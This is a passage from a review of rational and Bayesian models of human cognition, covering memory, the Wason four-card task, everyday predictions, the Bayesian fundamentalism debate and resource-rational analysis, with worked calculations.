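Herbert Simon, who had long studied how people make decisions with limited knowledge and computing power, criticized an earlier version of the memory analysis that Anderson had published with Robert Milson in 1989. Anderson and Milson had adapted a mathematical model of how people borrow library books rather than measuring the environment. They assumed that memories differ in how desirable they are, and that this desirability rises and falls over time, faster for some memories than for others. According to Anderson and Schooler, Simon claimed that the predictions rested on such auxiliary assumptions about the environment. If he was right, the predictions came more from the library model than from the idea that memory is optimal.

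Anderson and Schooler replied that the predictions directly reflect the structure of the environment and that the formal model had only obscured this. Their counts of headlines, speech and mail involve no assumptions about desirability yet have the same shapes as the memory curves, which is a good answer to the objection about the environment.

Rational analysis still needs some assumptions about the person to get from the odds that a memory will be needed to behavior. The theory assumes that memories become available in order of need, that their odds have a skewed distribution, and that the noise in people's estimates has a certain form. Anderson and Schooler stressed that these assumptions do not commit them to a particular mechanism. A process that considers many memories at once, giving more resources to the likelier ones, would behave in the same way as a search through them one at a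 time. But without some assumptions of this kind, we can't use counts of words in headlines to predict how long a person takes to recall a word.

Need odds depend on how recently a person used a memory and on how closely the present context resembles those in which it was useful before. A follow-up, *Recency and Context*, tested the theory's assumption that these two influences are independent, and the results of four behavioral experiments were inconsistent with it. A researcher who has records of the environment can respond to such a failure by counting how recency and context combine, rather than having to choose another assumption, as someone who only assumed an environment would.

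### The four-card task

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason introduced a reasoning task that became a standard example of human irrationality. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible faces are A, K, 2 and 7. The experimenter states a rule, such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The experimenter then asks which cards a person must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

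Only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule, so the logically correct choice is to turn over the A and the 7. In an experiment that Wason published with Philip Johnson-Laird in 1970, 4% of people chose those two cards. The most common choice, made by 46%, was the A and the 2, even though the 2 cannot break the rule. Another 33% chose the A alone.

Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, argued that people treat the task as a choice between experiments and turn over the cards they expect to be most informative. One of their examples is the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people sick. It is worth asking people who have eaten tripe how they feel, and asking people who feel sick what they ate. Asking healthy people whether they have eaten tripe could refute the hypothesis, but few people eat tripe, so most of these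 conversations would reveal nothing.

In the model, p is the first part of the rule (a vowel) and q is the second (an even number). The two hypotheses are dependence, under which every card with p also has q, and independence, under which having p does not change the probability that a card has q. The probability of p is the same under both hypotheses, and so is the probability of q on cards without p. Uncertainty is the entropy, in bits, of a person's beliefs about the two hypotheses, so it is one bit if they are equally likely at first. The value of a card is the expected reduction in this uncertainty from turning it over.

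Suppose that P(p) = 0.1 and that P(q) on cards without p is 0.2.

- **The p card (A).** Under dependence, the other side must be q. Under independence, it is q with probability 0.2. The overall probability of finding q is therefore 0.6, and finding it raises the probability of dependence to 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. Finding not-q refutes dependence and leaves none. The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits, so the card is worth 0.61 bits.
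- **The q card (2).** Under dependence, 10% of all cards have p and q, and 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% have q without p, so the other side is p with probability 0.10/0.28 = 0.36. Under independence, this probability is 0.1. Finding p raises the probability of dependence to 0.78, and not finding it lowers the probability to 0.42. The card is worth 0.07 bits.
- **The not-q card (7).** Finding p would refute dependence, but the overall probability of this is only 0.05. Finding not-p raises the probability of dependence only to 0.53. The card is worth 0.05 bits.
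- **The not-p card (K).** Both hypotheses give the same probabilities for the other side, so the card is worth nothing.

To compare the model with behavior, Oaksford and Chater combined 34 versions of the task from 13 studies, with 845 participants. The table also gives the values the cards would have if p and q each occurred half the time.

| Card | Value when p and q are rare (bits) | Value when each occurs half the time (bits) | Average share of people who chose it |
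|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.61 | 0.31 | 89% |
| q | 0.07 | 0.02 | 62% |
| not-q | 0.05 | 0.31 | 25% |
| not-p | 0 | 0 | 16% |

When p and q are rare, the cards rank in the same order by value as by popularity. The model predicts only this order, so it does not explain why 62% of people choose the q card and 25% the not-q card when the two cards' values are so close in this example, or why anyone chooses the not-p card. When Oaksford and Chater modeled which cards people tend to choose together, they added a small constant to every card's value, arguing that some people don't analyze the task properly.

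If p and q each occur half the time, the most valuable cards are p and not-q, the ones that logic requires. The same Bayesian model can justify either the common answer or the logical one, depending on how rare p and q are. Oaksford and Chater claim that people treat them as rare, and call this the rarity assumption.

Nobody had measured whether this assumption was correct, and it is false for the numbers in Wason's task, since half of all whole numbers are even. Oaksford and Chater argued that people bring the assumption from ordinary life, where rules usually connect uncommon things. Most words apply to a small minority of objects and events, and very few people have any given disease. They also cited Anderson's analysis of how people judge causes, which had yielded prior probabilities of about 0.25 for a cause and 0.27 for an effect. These arguments are reasonable, but the last one uses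 people's judgments as evidence about the environment. Oaksford and Chater acknowledged that testing the assumption would require the kind of environmental analysis Anderson had proposed.

The rarity assumption leads to further predictions. A word usually applies to fewer things than its negation does, so a negated q should be common, which makes the q card less valuable. For a rule such as "if there is an A on one side, there is not a 2 on the other", the model therefore predicts that people will favor the card showing 2, which could break the rule. In the studies that Oaksford and Chater combined, people turned over that card about three times as often as the card showing another number. But this result was already known, and Jonathan Evans had explained it as a tendency to choose the cards the rule mentions.

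Evans and David Over also argued that the model was wrong as a standard of rationality and that it could not account for the results of several experiments, including some by Kris Kirby, who had varied the probability of p. A measure of learning based on uncertainty can miss a change in belief. Someone whose confidence in a rule drops from 75% to 25% is exactly as uncertain as before. Oaksford and Chater replied in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996) that an equivalent measure meets the concern about rationality. One such measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old, which is positive whenever beliefs change. Averaged over the possible results of turning a card, it equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so the model assigns the cards the same values as before. They also modified the model to account for the disputed experiments.

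Donald Laming made the more basic criticism that Oaksford and Chater's psychological assumptions were unjustifiable and that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic. Oaksford and Chater defended their assumptions as sensible. Both sides accepted Bayes' rule but disagreed about which cards an ideal reasoner would turn over, because the answer depends on how one describes the problem. Choosing the description that fits people's answers does little to show that those answers are optimal unless someone has measured how common the features in everyday rules are.

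### Predicting life spans and film earnings

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, studied judgments for which the relevant statistics are available. They asked people to predict, for example, how much a film will earn in total if it has earned $10 million so far, or how long an 18-year-old man will live. Research by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had led many psychologists to think that such judgments rely on error-prone shortcuts that ignore prior probabilities.

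Let t be the amount so far and T the total. If a person is equally likely to encounter the film or the man at any point, the likelihood of t is 1/T when T is at least t, and zero otherwise. For totals of at least t, the posterior is therefore proportional to the prior divided by T. Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the posterior median as the best prediction, so the true total is equally likely to be higher or lower. The prediction rule depends on the shape of the prior.

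| Prior | Examples | Best prediction of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Life spans, film running times | Near the average while t is well below it, then slightly more than t |
| Power law, proportional to T^−γ | Film earnings, lengths of poems | 2^(1/γ) × t |
| Erlang, proportional to T × exp(−T/β) | Time in the US House of Representatives, reigns of pharaohs | t + β ln 2 |

With a power-law prior, the posterior probability that the total exceeds some value x is (t/x)^γ. Setting this to one half gives x = 2^(1/γ) × t, so the best prediction is always the same multiple of t. For film earnings the multiple is about 1.5, so the best prediction is a total of about $9 million for a film that has earned $6 million so far, and about $60 million for one that has earned $40 million.

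An Erlang prior rises and then falls off exponentially. Dividing it by T leaves an exponential, and the posterior probability that the total exceeds x is exp(−(x − t)/β). Setting this to one half gives x = t + β ln 2, so the best prediction adds the same amount to t, however long something has already lasted.

Neither rule would work for life spans. Multiplying current age by 1.5 would give a predicted life span of 15 years for a 10-year-old girl and 112 for her 75-year-old grandfather. Life spans in the researchers' data were roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16. With that distribution as the prior, the best prediction is about 85 for a man of 75 and about 101 for a man of 96.

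Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the priors from public sources, including the earnings of 5,302 films, the lengths of 1,000 poems and the careers of 2,150 members of the House. They then surveyed 350 undergraduates in two groups. Each participant answered one question on each of five topics, with t chosen at random from five values. They compared the median answer for each value of t with the Bayesian prediction.

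The medians were indistinguishable from the Bayesian predictions for life spans, film running times, film earnings, poems and time in the House. They were still close for cake baking times, which have an irregular distribution that no simple formula describes. The results also ruled out a simpler Bayesian model that uses the same vague prior for everything and always predicts twice t. Griffiths and Tenenbaum measured the priors for these six topics and adjusted nothing to fit the answers, so their test was much more demanding than the test of the card model.

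The other three topics were less straightforward. The researchers dropped the question about the length of marriages because 52% of people said the marriage would last forever. Predictions for pharaohs' reigns had the right form but were too high. The true value of β was about 9.3, so a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years should rule for about 17.5 in total. When the researchers asked 35 other students how long a typical pharaoh reigned, the median answer was 30 years, which implies a β of 17.9 and a prediction of 23.4 years for the same pharaoh. A prior with this β fitted the original answers well. But that prior describes what students believe about ancient Egypt, so only the form of the predictions reflects the real environment.

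Experts disagreed about the true distribution of time spent on hold on the telephone, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum chose the prior that best fitted people's answers, a power law with γ = 2.43. Under this prior, someone who has waited three minutes should expect to wait about four in total. They suggested that researchers could use predictions in this way to discover what people believe about the world. This method may be useful, but it assumes that people reason optimally, so it provides no evidence that they do.

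All of these comparisons use group medians. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) proposed that the medians' accuracy came mainly from combining many people's answers. They built simple approximations to the Bayesian model in which each person knows only a few instances of the quantity being predicted, and found that a group of such people could produce the same medians.

As an extreme example, suppose each person asked to predict the life span of a 40-year-old man recalls one man who lived past 40 and answers with his age at death. One person might say 52 and another 91. Most of these answers would be poor predictions, but the median of many answers would be close to the Bayesian prediction.

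The two accounts make different predictions about individuals. If people know the whole distribution, everyone asked about the same value of t should give roughly the same answer, and each person's answers should follow the right curve as t changes. If they rely on a few instances, answers to the same question should vary widely between people. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked each participant about only one value of t per topic, so their data don't show whether any one person's answers follow the curve. The data support Bayesian predictions of a group's median answer, but the group's accuracy is also compatible with Mozer and colleagues' view that each member knows very little.

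## The charge of Bayesian fundamentalism and the replies, 2011 to 2020

By 2011 psychologists had published Bayesian models of word learning, categorization, causal reasoning and other topics. Few of the modelers had measured the environment the way Anderson and Schooler did with headlines or Griffiths and Tenenbaum did with film earnings. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued that a good fit meant less than it seemed to, because so little outside these models constrained them. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published their article with replies from other researchers, and the dispute continued elsewhere for several years.

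### Explanation without mechanism

Jones and Love used the term Bayesian Fundamentalism for the view that rational analysis alone can explain human behavior once a researcher has found the right probabilistic description of the task. On this view, the researcher does not need to know what process produces the behavior, how people represent the information, or how much memory and time they have.

"Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?" (Jones and Love, 2011) described Behaviorism as a precedent for Bayesian fundamentalism. Behaviorism dominated American psychology for much of the first half of the twentieth century. Behaviorists tried to explain behavior from stimuli and rewards without referring to anything inside the head. A Bayesian model does contain hypotheses and beliefs. But if its builder won't say whether people actually have them, they are part of the task description, and the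 model again only relates inputs to outputs.

Jones and Love also compared rational analysis to evolutionary psychology, which explains mental traits as adaptations to problems that human ancestors faced. Nobody can observe the ancestral environment, so it is easy to imagine one in which a given trait would have been useful. They complained that rational analysts likewise seldom base their assumptions about the environment on measurement. Natural selection also favors organisms that leave more offspring, and these need not be the ones that make the most accurate inferences.

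They considered Bayesian inference itself conceptually trivial. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule for two competing hypotheses shows why:

ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + ln(likelihood ratio).

Bayes' rule adds the support each hypothesis gets from independent pieces of evidence to its prior support, and the hypothesis with the most support wins. A model's psychological content has to come from the modeler's other assumptions, mainly which hypotheses people consider and what probabilities are assigned to them. Jones and Love objected that modelers often leave unclear which of these assumptions are claims about the mind and which just make the calculation possible.

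A task usually has several rational theories, but Jones and Love found that researchers rarely compare them. Laming's dispute with Oaksford and Chater over the four-card task is an exception. When a researcher publishes only one model, readers cannot tell how many other descriptions of the task would have fitted equally well, or how many the researcher tried and dropped.

Jones and Love also argued that many Bayesian models restate theories that psychologists already had. For example, exemplar models of categorization assume that people compare a new item with every remembered member of each category. In 1995 Gregory Ashby and Leola Alfonso-Reese showed that this comparison is equivalent to a standard statistical method for estimating how probable the item is under each category. The equivalence explains why the process works well, but it adds no predictions to those of the exemplar model.

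One of their main examples came from an experiment they published with Yasuaki Sakamoto in 2008 on how people learn the variability of a category. Suppose a learner keeps a running estimate of a category's average, moves it halfway toward each new item, and judges variability by how far items fall from the current estimate. If the estimate starts at 3 and the items are 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, the average squared distance is about 4.0. In the order 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5, it is about 6.8. The true variance is 4 in both cases, so a rational model that ignores order predicts no difference. Sakamoto and colleagues used a process model of this kind to predict an effect of order, and they found one.

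Jones and Love recommended an "Enlightened" alternative that would combine rational analysis with theories of mechanism. Researchers would treat the hypotheses in a Bayesian model, and the algorithm that approximates the inference, as claims about the mind that experiments can test. Some researchers were already doing this. In 2010 Adam Sanborn, Griffiths and Daniel Navarro studied learners that track only a few possible ways of grouping items into categories, because considering all of them would take too long. A learner that tracks only one grouping tends to keep the one that fit the early items, so the order of the items affects what it learns.

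### The commentaries

The most direct reply was *The imaginary fundamentalists*, by six Bayesian modelers (Chater, Goodman and colleagues, 2011). They wrote that Jones and Love's arguments would be a necessary corrective if Bayesian Fundamentalism existed, but that it did not. They said the field is deeply concerned with algorithms, representations and eventually neural circuits, and compares models rigorously, both within and across papers.

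The record supports Chater and colleagues on the field's stated aims. Griffiths (2010) had already described a "function-first" strategy, which begins with the problems that minds solve and then tries to reduce the solutions to psychological and neural processes. He contrasted it with the "mechanism-first" strategy of many researchers who model the mind with neural networks. Marr's levels of analysis imply much the same program. But Jones and Love were mostly criticizing what researchers did in individual papers, and a plan to study mechanism later doesn't constrain a current model. Chater and colleagues also said that the field pays close attention to the structure of the environment "when available". But nobody has measured that structure for much of everyday reasoning, which is what Jones and Love had complained about.

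*Enlightenment grows from fundamentals* (2011) agreed that researchers should combine the two kinds of theory but called the choice between fundamentalism and enlightenment false, because the richer models grow out of the abstract work. The commentary also disputed the experiment on category learning, arguing that the model Sakamoto and colleagues had called rational was badly misspecified because it assumed that categories do not change over time. If categories can change, the sequence 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 is good evidence that this category has changed, and an ideal learner should pay attention to order.

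That is a fair objection to the conclusion that people were irrational. It also illustrates the critics' worry, because the process model had predicted the effect of order in advance, while the better rational model came after the result. *Post hoc rationalism in science* made this its main charge. It argued that Jones and Love had defined the problem too narrowly, and that Bayesian Fundamentalism is one case of a wider tendency to describe people's judgments as rational and optimal after the data are known.

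### The trade-off between prior and likelihood

Suppose a person's bets show that she considers one hypothesis four times as likely as another. Under Bayes' rule, these posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. She may have had no initial preference and found the evidence fairly strong (1 × 4), strongly favored the hypothesis from the start and learned nothing from the evidence (4 × 1), or started with a mild preference that the evidence strengthened (2 × 2). A modeler who is free to choose both numbers can fit any single judgment, so the fit is not evidence that the person followed Bayes' rule.

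More judgments reduce this freedom. If the person receives a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength, the three accounts no longer agree.

| Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Odds after one piece of evidence | Odds after two | Probability after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 94% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 89% |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 80% |

An experimenter could also measure her prior directly by asking for her opinion before she sees any evidence. Either test works only if the modeler keeps the numbers fixed. If her second answer is 80%, a defender of the account in the top row can still say she thought the second piece of evidence merely repeated the first.

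Choices can be explained in more ways than stated probabilities can, because they also depend on how bad each error would be. A doctor who orders a test may think the disease is likely, or may think it is unlikely but terrible to miss.

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald proved the complete class theorem, which makes part of this freedom precise. A decision rule specifies what to do after each possible observation, and it is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Wald showed that, for given likelihoods and costs of errors, every admissible rule has the lowest expected cost under some prior, provided that the number of possible states is finite and mild technical conditions hold.

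In the faint-light detection task with a d′ of 1.2, for example, saying yes whenever the internal response exceeds 1.0 is optimal for a person who expects the light on 38% of trials. Any other criterion is optimal for some other percentage. If the experimenter never finds out what the person expected, the person's criterion cannot count against the claim that he or she is an ideal observer.

Rahnev and Denison's point that some prior can make any decision rule optimal needs qualifying, because the theorem doesn't make every behavior optimal. For example, a person who says yes when the response is below 0.6 reports 27% of the lights and has false alarms on 73% of the trials without a light. Reversing her answers would raise her hits to 73% and lower her false alarms to 27%. That is better whether or not the light is on, so no prior makes her rule optimal. To call it optimal, a theorist would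 have to change the costs or the likelihoods as well.

A prior that makes a behavior optimal may also fail to explain it. Suppose A comes next 70% of the time, and a person names A 70% of the time and B otherwise. This rule is admissible, because any rule that names A more often does worse when B comes next. The prior that makes it optimal is 50/50, since anyone who thought one outcome more likely would do better by always naming that one. But under a 50/50 prior every other mixture is equally good, so the prior doesn't explain why the person names A 70% of the time. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the prior matches the environment, or whether anything in the person's head corresponds to it.

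### "Just-so" stories

The psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis also centered their critique on the freedom to adjust priors, likelihoods and costs. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), they argued that this freedom makes the models unfalsifiable, and that Bayesian theories rarely predict data better than other, simpler theories. They also found little evidence that neurons compute in a Bayesian way. The title refers to Rudyard Kipling's children's tales about how animals got their features, and Bowers and Davis applied it to mathematical analyses that can "explain almost any behavior as optimal".

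One of the models in dispute was the Bayesian Reader, which Dennis Norris published in 2006 to explain how people recognize printed words. The model's reader gathers noisy evidence about a word over time and combines it with a prior based on how common each word is. Suppose each instant of looking doubles the odds of the correct word over its closest rival, and the reader responds when the odds reach 100 to 1. If the two words are equally common, this takes about 6.6 instants. If the correct word is ten times as common as its rival, it takes about 3.3, and if it is ten times as rare, about 10. Each tenfold increase in frequency therefore shortens the time by the same amount, which is consistent with people's recognition times falling roughly in proportion to the logarithm of a word's frequency.

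According to the model, this pattern occurs because a reader who ignored frequency would be slower or make more mistakes. But psychologists had known about the effect of word frequency for decades, and older theories explained it by assuming that common words need less evidence to trigger recognition. In this example, the two explanations are mathematically equivalent. Testing whether reading is optimal therefore requires predictions on which they differ.

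The slow-speed prior, which they also criticized, has a similar problem, because changing its shape at high speeds would let it fit the opposite illusion.

In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater, Norris and colleagues (2012) replied that the critics had misdescribed why researchers build Bayesian models and how they use them, and had not compared the framework with specific alternatives. They argued that a solution's optimality justifies a teleological explanation, which explains a behavior by the purpose it serves.

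Bowers and Davis (2012) replied that researchers must assume people are nearly optimal even to begin such an analysis, and that in practice they take a model's success as evidence for that assumption. They cited the Bayesian Reader, whose teleological explanation seems to amount to the claim that people read nearly optimally.

Griffiths and colleagues are right that a general framework can be useful even if no experiment could refute it, as calculus is in physics. But a teleological explanation makes an empirical claim, that people behave as they do because that behavior works well. A good fit to existing data only weakly supports this claim. Showing that behavior changes when the best solution changes would help, as in the experiments in which people became less ready to report a light once lights were rare. A similar test for reading would change how often words appear and check whether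 recognition times change accordingly.

### Selected tasks and selected models

In *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* (2013), the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized probabilistic models of language, intuitive physics and prediction. *Response to Marcus & Davis (2013)* (2014), a blog post by one of the modelers they criticized, restates their two charges. "Task selection" means reporting the tasks where a model succeeds and leaving out evidence against it. "Model selection" means adjusting a model by hand to suit each task.

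To illustrate task selection, Marcus and Davis looked at research on how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. People's judgments resemble those of a model that simulates the physics correctly but is uncertain about where the blocks are. If people have such a simulator, they should also be good at predicting which way a balance beam will tip, so Marcus and Davis applied the same model to balance beams in a supplement to their paper. Suppose three weights hang two units to the left of the pivot and two hang four units to the right, all equally heavy. The turning forces are 3 × 2 = 6 and 2 × 4 = 8, so the right side goes down. A simulator that misjudges each distance by about half a unit would get this right about 87% of the time. But Robert Siegler had found in the 1970s that young children count the weights and ignore the distances, which always gives the wrong answer to this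 problem.

One can reply that people may simulate a realistic scene but use a rule for a schematic problem. This is plausible and defends the model of towers, but it also means that the model's success with towers does not justify predictions about what people will do with beams. This leaves a much narrower theory than "people have an intuitive physics engine".

On model selection, Marcus and Davis recalculated the predictions of two published models after changing some of their components. One was Griffiths and Tenenbaum's model of how people predict the length of a poem. Its prior depends on which collection of poems the modeler chooses. The other came from Michael Frank and Noah Goodman's 2012 study of communication, in which participants saw three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and bet on which one a speaker meant by a single word.

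If the word is "blue", the speaker could mean either of the blue objects. But someone who meant the circle would probably have said "circle", which applies to only one object. Frank and Goodman assumed that speakers choose each true word with a probability proportional to how informative it is, which they measured as one divided by the number of objects it fits. For the blue circle, "circle" scores 1 and "blue" scores 1/2, so the speaker says "blue" with probability 1/3. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" both score 1/2, so the probability is 1/2. If the objects are equally likely at first, the listener should think that "blue" means the square with probability

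(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6.

If speakers instead always chose the most informative word, as an ideal speaker would, nobody would call the circle "blue", and the probability would be 1. If they chose at random among the true words, it would be 0.5. The assumption about how speakers choose therefore matters as much as Bayes' rule, and the theory that people communicate rationally doesn't determine it.

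The people who had built the disputed models replied in *Relevant and Robust* (Goodman, Frank and colleagues, 2015), written with Griffiths, Joshua Tenenbaum, Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick. As the title indicates, they judged the models relevant and robust. The communication model does have some robustness. Psychologists have used probabilistic rules like the one in the model since Duncan Luce proposed one in 1959, so Frank and Goodman did not invent theirs just for this model. And if speakers favor informative words even slightly, the listener should favor the square. But the strength of that preference could be anything from just over 50% to 100%, so here too rationality determines the direction of the effect but not its size.

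Marcus and Davis also objected to treating "probabilistic" and "optimal" as equivalent. A model can represent uncertainty with probabilities and still have the wrong prior, the wrong likelihood or a poor decision rule. If such a model predicts people's behavior well, it does so by describing how they think, and its success is not evidence that they are optimal.

### Counting the cost of computation

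Some researchers responded to these criticisms by including the mind's limits in the problem that the mind is supposed to solve. Richard Lewis, Andrew Howes and Satinder Singh proposed a version of this in 2014, under the name computational rationality. They asked which program would earn the most in a given environment if it had to run on a particular limited machine. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, presented a general method that brings together similar work in psychology, economics, neuroscience and linguistics. Let H be the set of procedures that a mind could run. The resource-rational procedure is the one that maximizes

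expected utility of the result − expected cost of the computation.

The method follows Anderson's steps, but the researcher also proposes a class of algorithms that the mind might use, specifies the computational resources they require, and looks for the algorithm that best balances accuracy against resource use. Lieder and Griffiths make their assumptions about the mind's limits explicit, whereas Anderson kept such assumptions to a minimum. They do this partly because they are concerned that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given observation. Assuming rationality and assuming realistic limits each rule out some of these mechanisms.

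A person who decides by imagining examples is a simple case. Suppose her experience implies that A is correct with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, but she can't read these numbers off directly. She can only bring to mind one possible outcome at a time, which is A with probability 0.7. If she imagines one outcome and answers accordingly, she is right when both the imagined outcome and the true one are A, or when both are B:

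0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

If she imagines more outcomes and goes with the majority, her accuracy gets closer to the 70% she would get by always answering A, but the gains shrink. In the table, a correct answer is worth one point. The last column gives the penalty per imagined outcome, or sample, at which each number of samples is the best choice.

| Samples | Correct answers | Best when each sample costs |
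|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50% | more than 0.080 points |
| 1 | 58% | 0.017 to 0.080 |
| 3 | 61% | 0.011 to 0.017 |
| 5 | 63% | 0.007 to 0.011 |
| No limit | 70% | nothing |

(Even numbers are missing because, when ties are broken at random, the last sample adds nothing.) Taking a single sample is the best choice across a wide range of sampling times, because it provides two-fifths of the improvement that any amount of thought could bring. Edward Vul, Goodman, Griffiths and Tenenbaum made this argument in *One and Done?* (2014). It could explain why some people name A 70% of the time and B the rest. This would look irrational if thinking took no time, but given that it does, they may be using their time well. Lieder and Griffiths claim more generally that resource-rational models can reconcile people's most impressive abilities with their apparent irrationality.

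In the one-sample account, the person has learned the right probabilities, and the 70% follows from them. Wald's theorem instead yields a 50/50 prior for this behavior, which contradicts what she has learned and doesn't explain the 70%.

### Percepts biased away from the prior

Researchers have applied the same reasoning to the senses, where the scarce resource is precision. Bayesian models of perception usually predict that people's estimates will shift toward whatever is common. Vertical and horizontal edges are the most common in natural scenes, so a line tilted slightly from vertical should look closer to vertical than it is. But in several experiments people saw such lines as more tilted than they were, and researchers called such percepts "anti-Bayesian".

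In 2015 Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker explained why perceived tilt can be biased away from the most common tilts. Their Bayesian model includes efficient coding, the idea that the nervous system allocates its limited precision to convey as much information as possible about the stimuli it usually receives. Under this assumption, the eye and brain distinguish common tilts more finely than rare ones. The noise in measuring a tilt θ, s(θ), is then inversely proportional to how common that tilt is, p(θ).

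Suppose a line produces the response that is typical of a 10° tilt. Noise increases with tilt, so larger tilts produce this response by mistake more often than smaller ones do. The evidence alone therefore suggests a tilt of more than 10°. The prior favors smaller tilts, so the final estimate depends on which influence is stronger.

The answer follows from a change of scale. Let F(θ) be the proportion of tilts in the environment that are smaller than θ. On the scale y = F(θ), all values are equally common and the noise has the same standard deviation σ everywhere, so the posterior for y is symmetric around the measurement. To get back to degrees, the observer applies the inverse function, G. Where tilts become rarer as θ grows, G curves upward, and averaging over noisy values of y gives a result that is too large. This happens once because the measurement varies from trial to trial, and again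 because the observer averages over the posterior. Each contributes σ²G″/2. Since G′ = 1/p and s = σ/p, the total is

average error ≈ σ²G″ = −a s²,

where a is the slope of the logarithm of the prior at that tilt.

If the noise is the same for all tilts, the error is instead +a s², as in the formula for the slow-motion illusion. The two models therefore predict biases of equal size in opposite directions. If the prior falls off in proportion to 1/θ, then a is −0.1 at 10°. With noise of 2°, the ordinary model predicts that the line will appear tilted by 9.6°, and the model with efficient coding predicts 10.4°.

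Wei and Stocker also predicted that the bias would depend on the source of the noise. Noise in the picture itself, such as a patch of lines with scattered orientations, does not shrink near vertical, so it should push estimates toward vertical in the ordinary way. They found that both predictions matched published data on perceived orientation and spatial frequency (how finely spaced a pattern of stripes is).

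The model addresses one of Jones and Love's complaints by removing a part that theorists could previously adjust. Measuring how common each orientation is fixes both the prior and how noise varies between orientations. Theorists can then adjust only the overall noise level and the penalty for errors.

A theorist still has considerable freedom in choosing the loss function. The calculation above assumes that the observer minimizes the average squared error, so the best estimate is the posterior mean. The median, which minimizes the average absolute error, gives half the bias. The most probable value gives a bias half as large as the mean's, but in the opposite direction, toward vertical. This choice also matters for the slow-speed prior. If low contrast merely makes an efficient code noisier, an observer who uses the mean should see low-contrast patterns as faster, the reverse of the usual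 finding, while one who uses the most probable value should see them as slower. A theorist who may choose a different loss function for each illusion can therefore explain biases in both directions.

### Is the cost one more adjustable part?

The same objection applies to the cost of computation. If theorists can choose it freely, they can make any behavior resource-rational by assigning no cost to the procedure people use and a very high cost to all others. The sampling example is more restrictive because it assigns every sample the same cost, but a theorist can still find a cost that justifies any odd number of samples. If a theorist infers from a person's 58% accuracy that each sample must cost her 0.03 points, the theorist has restated her accuracy as a cost.

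The cost can be tested by using the same value to predict a second result. At 0.03 points per sample, the person should also use one sample when A is correct with probability 0.8, and be right 68% of the time. If the experimenter triples the reward for a correct answer, the cost relative to the reward falls to 0.01, so she should use five samples and her accuracy in the original task should rise from 58% to 63%. If her accuracy stays at 58%, either the cost is wrong or she isn't balancing cost against accuracy.

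In 2018, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues ran two experiments of this type on anchoring, people's tendency to keep a numerical estimate too close to their first guess. Suppose a first guess is off by 100, each round of thought halves the error, and people stop when another round would reduce the error by less than the time is worth. If the time for a round is worth 2 units of error, they stop with an error of about 3. If it is worth 10, they stop at 12.5. The remaining bias should therefore depend on how much time is worth. The experimenters set the penalties for time and for errors separately. People adjusted their first guess less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher.

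This is better evidence than a fit with an adjustable cost, because the experimenters controlled the costs. But it only tests the predicted direction of an effect, and almost any theory in which people respond to incentives would predict the same direction. In 2009, Howes, Lewis and Alonso Vera tried to predict amounts. In one of their tasks, people had to respond to two signals in a set order. If each response time varies with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, the responses come in the wrong order 16% of the time with a planned gap of 71 milliseconds between them, and 2% of the time with a gap of 142 milliseconds. A person whose responses vary twice as much needs gaps twice as long for the same error rates. Given the payments for speed and accuracy and the variability of a person's responses, a researcher can calculate the best gap without fitting it to the gaps that people leave.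 Ernst and Banks's ridge experiment had the same advantage.

Some results count against a simple version of the theory. If thinking carried a penalty of its own, people earning points in timed tasks should decide too quickly, but in the studies that Rahnev and Denison reviewed, they were usually too slow. People may dislike mistakes more than the points imply, but that explanation makes the utility adjustable again, so someone would have to measure that dislike in another task.

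In *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, Rahnev (2020) distinguished the method of resource-rational analysis from the claim that people are resource-rational, a distinction that applies to the whole dispute. He welcomed the method as a way for experimenters to identify people's limits, but thought the article sometimes slipped into making the claim. He acknowledged that Lieder and Griffiths stop short of asserting it outright and do not expect people's shortcuts to be perfect. A researcher can use the optimum under a proposed limit to test whether that limit is real, so a failed prediction is useful, whereas someone already convinced that people are resource-rational will read the same failure as a sign that the model assumed the wrong limit.

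Many of a neural network's limits are recorded, including the number of parameters, the amount of data and the length of training. Its bias toward simple solutions is not recorded, so a theorist who represents it by adding a complexity penalty to the loss, as in a later model of transformers, has to fit the size of that penalty on some networks before predicting others.

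## Neural networks compared with known optimal solutions, 2016 to 2026

Jones and Love complained that modelers of the mind could choose the goal, the environment and the prior to suit the data. Researchers who train a neural network on a task they invented don't have that freedom. They know the objective and can retrain the network. If the program that generates the training data is simple enough, they can also calculate the best answer to every input before training starts. They can then change the environment and check whether the network's behavior changes as the calculation predicts.

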